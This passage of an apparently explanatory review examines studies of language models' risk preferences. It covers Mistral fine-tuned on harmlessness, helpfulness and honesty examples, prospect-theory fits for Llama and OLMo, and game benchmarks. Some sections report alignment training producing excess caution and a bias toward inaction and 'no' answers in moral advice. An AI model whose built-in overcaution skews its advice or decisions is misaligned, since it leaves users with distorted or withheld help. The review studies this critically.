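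Ouyang and colleagues describe each model's risk preferences as stable, which is fairly accurate when only the amounts of money change but less accurate across tasks. Models that invested more at small stakes usually did so at large ones too. But GPT-4o called itself risk-neutral in 99% of its answers and staked only $3.39 of its $10, while Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, rated its willingness to take risks at 7 every time and never staked anything. Across the 50 models, the average stake and the average choice of gamble correlate at about −0.06, so a model's caution in one task doesn't predict its caution in the other.

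### Training on 178 examples

For the training experiment, Ouyang and colleagues concentrated on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model from 2023. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) using 58 questions about harmlessness, 59 about helpfulness and 61 about honesty, each with a good and a bad answer. For a request to explain how to make a bomb, for example, the good answer is a refusal. They trained one version of the model on each group of questions and a fourth on all 178.

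The paper calls its starting model the "base model", which normally means a model that has only been pretrained, but Mistral had already trained this one to follow instructions. The experiment therefore tests the effect of additional alignment training, not the difference between a pretrained model and a chat model.

| Version | Called itself risk-averse | Own rating (0–10) | Stake out of $10 | Gamble chosen (1–6) | Stocks (0–10) |
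|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35 of 100 | 6.28 | 5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 100 of 100 | 6.27 | 3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful | 100 of 100 | 7.02 | 4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 100 of 100 | 6.03 | 3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 100 of 100 | 4.05 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

The version trained on all three goals took less risk in every task. Training on one goal at a time had mixed results. The helpful version always called itself risk-averse, yet it rated its willingness to take risks higher than the starting model did and put more into stocks. The honest version also put more into stocks. The harmless version staked about $2 less, but its averages in the three other numerical tasks changed by less than half a point.

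The starting model may have had little risk preference for training to change. The standard deviation of its choices among the six gambles was 1.74, and choosing at random would give 1.71. On the two-option ethics questions, it scored between 47% and 56%, about what guessing would give. The version trained on all three goals scored between 95% and 100%. The training may have taught the model to give definite answers, some of which happened to be cautious. However, the starting model wasn't simply guessing in the gambling tasks, because it took more risk when told to.

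It is also unclear how the starting model described its own attitude to risk. In the training experiment, it reportedly called itself risk-loving 54 times in 100 and never neutral. In the survey of 50 models, the same model called itself risk-loving in 4% of its answers and neutral in 54%, even though its averages for the other four tasks are identical in both.

No single degree of risk aversion fits the version trained on all three goals. Its stake of $1.05 out of $10 corresponds to a *γ* of about 0.6. With $100 it staked nothing in any trial, which would require a *γ* of about 12 even if it could bet only whole dollars. But when the six gambles were ten times larger, it still chose the second one, which implies a *γ* between 1.16 and 3.46.

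### Telling the trained models to take risks

Ouyang and colleagues then told each version that it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent and repeated the tasks.

| Version | Stake when told it was risk-loving | Stake when told it was risk-averse | Stocks when told it was risk-loving | Stocks when told it was risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.76 | 1.78 | 7.23 | 3.56 |
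| Harmless | 9.00 | 0.10 | 7.12 | 3.54 |
| Helpful | 8.62 | 3.92 | 8.70 | 4.53 |
| Honest | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.30 | 4.27 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.92 | 3.61 |

They conclude that alignment creates a lasting bias towards caution that instructions can't easily override. But the harmless version took about as much risk as the starting model when told to be risk-loving.

The version trained on all three goals stayed cautious, but it hardly responded to instructions in either direction. It staked $1.05 without an instruction and nothing when told that it loved risk. It also chose the second gamble every time under all three instructions, although a very risk-averse agent should have taken the certain 28. This looks more like a fixed answer than a strong preference. If the gambles always appeared in the same order, the model may have learned to answer "B" regardless of the content, and shuffling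 them would test this.

Two other results suggest that training on all three goals changed Mistral in unintended ways. Its score on a test of recognising sentiment fell from 70% to 17%, and its score on riddles fell from 33% to 10%. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen model on the same examples, and none had comparable drops on either test.

Two more versions of Mistral would have made the experiment much more informative. Training one on 178 questions about an unrelated subject would show how much any fine-tuning changes the answers. Training the other on the *bad* answers in the ethics set should increase its risk-taking if the ethical content matters. Ouyang and colleagues checked one alternative explanation, that the word "risk" in the training examples caused the change. The word appears in some of the harmlessness questions but in none about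 helpfulness or honesty.

### Ethics scores and investment forecasts

The paper's headline result comes from comparing all five models before and after training. Ouyang and colleagues fitted the line

change in risk-taking = *a* + *b* × change in ethics score

separately for four of the tasks. The slope *b* was negative each time, and they summarise the results as a 2% to 8% drop in risk-taking for each 10% rise in ethics.

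Each regression uses more than 2,000 answers, but these come from only five models. Averaged over the three groups of questions, Mistral's ethics score rose by 47 percentage points, Llama's by 37, Qwen's by 20 and GPT-3.5's by 11, while GPT-4o's fell by 2. Mistral and Llama gained most partly because they started near chance, and they may also be the models that fine-tuning changed most overall. GPT-4o changed little in either ethics or risk-taking, but this is little evidence of whether OpenAI's original training made it cautious, because that training was complete before the fine-tuning began.

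The 50-model survey provides weaker support. Models ranked safer on a leaderboard run by the company Enkrypt AI tended to be more risk-averse, but the safety rankings accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the questionnaire and stock-market tasks.

Ouyang and colleagues also had the Mistral versions read transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss a company's results with investors. The models rated each company's plans to cut or raise capital spending on a scale from −1 to 1. The average score was 0.124 for the starting model, 0.050 for the harmless version and 0.001 for the version trained on all three goals. Ouyang and colleagues interpret the decline as excessive caution that could lead to underinvestment.

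But this is a reading task in which the model takes no risks. "No change" and "no information is provided" both count as 0, so a model that more often answers that a passage doesn't mention spending will have an average near 0. The separate harmless, helpful and honest versions also predicted companies' later spending better than the starting model did, which is hard to reconcile with a harmful bias. Only the version trained on all three goals lost its predictive value.

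### Bold answers from Llama and OLMo

*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) seems to contradict these results. It concludes that two chat models that had been through alignment training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, have a strong tendency to take risks.

The researchers told the models to act as each of 400 fictional people and offered them gambles. One gamble paid $200 with a probability of 30% and $100 otherwise, for an average of $130. The model chose between this gamble and each of seven sure amounts, from $200 down to $100. The amount at which it switched from the sure money to the gamble was roughly what the gamble was worth to it.

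Liu and colleagues fitted these answers to prospect theory, a model of how people make risky choices. It gives a gain *x* the value *x*^*α* and a loss of the same size the value −*λx*^*β*. If *α* is below 1, each extra unit of gain adds less value than the one before, which makes a player risk-averse, while an *α* above 1 makes a player risk-seeking. A *λ* above 1 means losses count for more than gains of the same size.

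Llama's average *α* was about 1.22, so if it took probabilities at face value, it would value a coin flip between $0 and $100 at about $57. Its *λ* was about 0.5, which means losses counted only about half as much as gains. OLMo was almost exactly risk-neutral, with an *α* of about 1.005 and a *λ* of about 1.03, so the description "strong" fits only Llama.

Even Llama's figures should be read with some caution. Liu and colleagues treat a *β* above 1 as a sign of risk-seeking, but in their formula it makes a gamble over losses less attractive than its average outcome. Their printed formula for what a gamble is worth also leaves out the step that converts value back into dollars. If their code left it out too, *α* doesn't measure risk preference in the usual way.

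The example gamble also can't distinguish moderate caution from risk neutrality. A player with square-root utility values it at $126.40 and a risk-neutral player at $130. The list has no sure amount between $125.99 and $141.42, so both players turn down the first and take the second. The prompt also states the gamble's average payoff, so a model can look risk-neutral just by comparing each sure amount with $130.

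The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In Ouyang and colleagues' survey, its average choice among the six gambles was 4.98, almost exactly the fifth gamble, which suits a player who is close to risk-neutral. It also put 6.8 out of 10 into stocks. In a similar task from Liu and colleagues, it put in 6.3 when answering as a man and 5.1 as a woman. Most of the apparent conflict comes from asking different questions. Ouyang and colleagues ask whether more alignment training changes a model's willingness to take risks, while Liu and colleagues ask how willing two finished models are. A model could become more cautious during training and still be willing to take risks. Neither study tested a pretrained version of the models.

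The fictional people may also have affected the answers. Llama classified 94.5% of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. Such answers reflect the model's assumptions about people more than its own preferences. But the fictional people made almost no difference to *α* in the gambling task, so they can't explain Llama's risk-taking there.

Liu and colleagues also tried to train the models to match each person's attitude to risk, using direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a preferred response more likely than a rejected one. Llama's *λ* fell from 0.42 to 0.16 for characters who should seek risk and rose from 0.32 to 0.55 for characters who should avoid it. Training can therefore make a model weigh losses more or less heavily depending on the examples, so alignment training may produce caution but doesn't have to.

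### A preference for doing nothing

Training might also make a model look cautious without changing its attitude to risk. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on two kinds of dilemma. Some set self-interest against the greater good, and in others an action would have better consequences overall but break a moral rule.

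In the second kind, the models usually favoured inaction, more than people did. Most models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded a question without changing the choice. Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. People showed neither bias in those dilemmas, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

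Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the biases probably come from the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. This comparison is closer to a test of the safety-tuning explanation than the Mistral experiment is, but it concerns inaction rather than risk.

In many games, the option that looks cautious is also to do nothing. A model biased toward inaction would stay home from the bar and keep its tokens, as GPT-4 Turbo mostly did in GAMA-Bench, and would stake little in the betting task. In the diner's dilemma, however, both options involve ordering a dish, so a bias toward inaction can't explain why GPT-4 Turbo chose the cheap one.

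A preference for doing nothing also doesn't seem to determine models' choices in every game. In the collective-risk dilemma, doing nothing means paying nothing, yet most models given the basic prompt paid about half their money, even when there was no risk.

Researchers could distinguish a preference for inaction from risk aversion by changing the starting position. They could place the tokens in the pot and let each player withdraw them, or put the players inside the bar and ask who wants to leave before it fills up. If the payoffs stay the same, a risk-averse player should make the same choice as before, while one that prefers inaction would leave its tokens in the pot and stay in the bar. Asking "Will you stay home?" instead of "Will you go?" would also test for the bias towards "no".

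### From training to play in a game

For safety tuning to explain conservative play by way of risk aversion, three things must be true:

- Safety tuning makes a model more risk-averse.
- A model that is risk-averse with gambles is also risk-averse in games with other players.
- That amount of risk aversion is enough to produce the choices that researchers observed.

The Mistral experiment tests only whether training raises risk aversion. Its evidence is moderate for the three goals combined and weak for harmlessness alone. The experiment used a small, older model and had no control group.

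None of these studies tests whether caution with gambles carries over to games, but four models appear in both GAMA-Bench and Ouyang and colleagues' survey. The last column gives the lowest attendance that fits each model's bar score.

| Model | Stake out of $10 | Gamble chosen (1–6) | Lowest attendance at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.87 | 2.34 | 14% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 4.44 | 2.00 | 22% |
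| GPT-3.5 | 3.86 | 3.68 | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 3.39 | 2.73 | 42% |

The two models that chose riskier gambles are also the two that probably went to the bar more often. Ranking the models by stake exactly reverses the order, with the biggest bettors going least often. Four models are far too few to settle the matter, and the two studies may have used different versions of some of them. But the table shows that the answer can depend on the measure of risk aversion.

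The caution appears too weak to explain a nearly empty bar. The stakes in the Mistral experiment imply a *γ* of 0.12 for the starting model, 0.19 for the harmless version and 0.61 for the version trained on all three goals. If these values carried over perfectly to GAMA-Bench's bar game, where a player also has at most 10 to gain, equilibrium attendance would be 59% for copies of the starting model, 58% for the harmless version and 49% for the version trained on all three goals. Risk aversion also can't explain the orders for the cheap dish.

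### Training a model to cooperate

Alignment training could also affect play directly, by teaching models to be fair or generous. Developers train chat models to help people and to give answers that people approve of, and a model might extend this to the other players in a game. In their preprint, Cheung and colleagues found that models were more altruistic in the self-interest dilemmas than a representative sample of 285 Americans. The large gifts in Li and Shirado's dictator game also suggest generosity, since caution plays no part in that game.

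This explanation doesn't easily account for GPT-4 Turbo, which kept most of its tokens. The wording of the prompt may partly explain why. GPT-4o nearly always contributed in Li and Shirado's one-round game, whose prompt stated no goal, but contributed little in GAMA-Bench, where the prompt told players to maximise their own tokens. The games differ in other ways too, but these results fit a model that is generous by default and follows instructions when given them. Training for helpfulness could encourage both tendencies.

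Training may well make models both more cautious and more cooperative. These effects would reinforce each other in the diner's dilemma if the model is cautious about prices, but they would work against each other in the public goods game. The average score in either game could therefore stay the same even if both tendencies grew.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The missing experiment would follow one model through its training. OLMo 2 is a suitable candidate because the Allen Institute for AI has released the pretrained model and versions from later stages of training. Researchers would start from a version that can follow instructions and train it on harmlessness examples. They would train a control version on the same number of examples about unrelated topics, such as cooking or geography. Repeating both training runs several times would show how much of any difference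 between the versions is due to chance.

Including the pretrained model takes extra care because it continues text rather than answering questions. Researchers could write the game as a passage that ends just before the player's choice and measure how likely the model is to continue with each option. These probabilities would also show whether training changed the model's preference or only made its answers more consistent.

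The tasks should be ones in which the explanations predict different changes. A player who becomes more risk-averse, more cooperative or more inclined to do nothing should change in these ways:

| Task | More risk-averse | More cooperative | More inclined to do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet part of $10 | Stakes less | No change | Stakes less |
| The $10 is already staked and the player can withdraw it | Withdraws more | No change | Withdraws less |
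| Dictator game | No change | Gives more | Gives less |
| Stag hunt | Hunts the hare more | Hunts the stag more | No clear prediction |

In the stag hunt, a model may hunt the hare simply because it expects the other player to do so, so a test of risk aversion needs a partner whose behaviour the model can predict. The prompt could state the probability that a programmed partner will hunt the stag. With the bar game's payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, a player who cares only about its own average payoff would hunt the stag if that probability were above 50%, and a player with square-root utility would do so above about 71%. For a player who values both players' payoffs equally, the threshold is only 25%.

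Two versions of the game would then be enough to tell these players apart. If the partner hunts the stag 40% of the time in the first and 60% in the second, the risk-averse player hunts the hare in both and the cooperative player hunts the stag in both. The player who cares only about its own average payoff switches from hare to stag.
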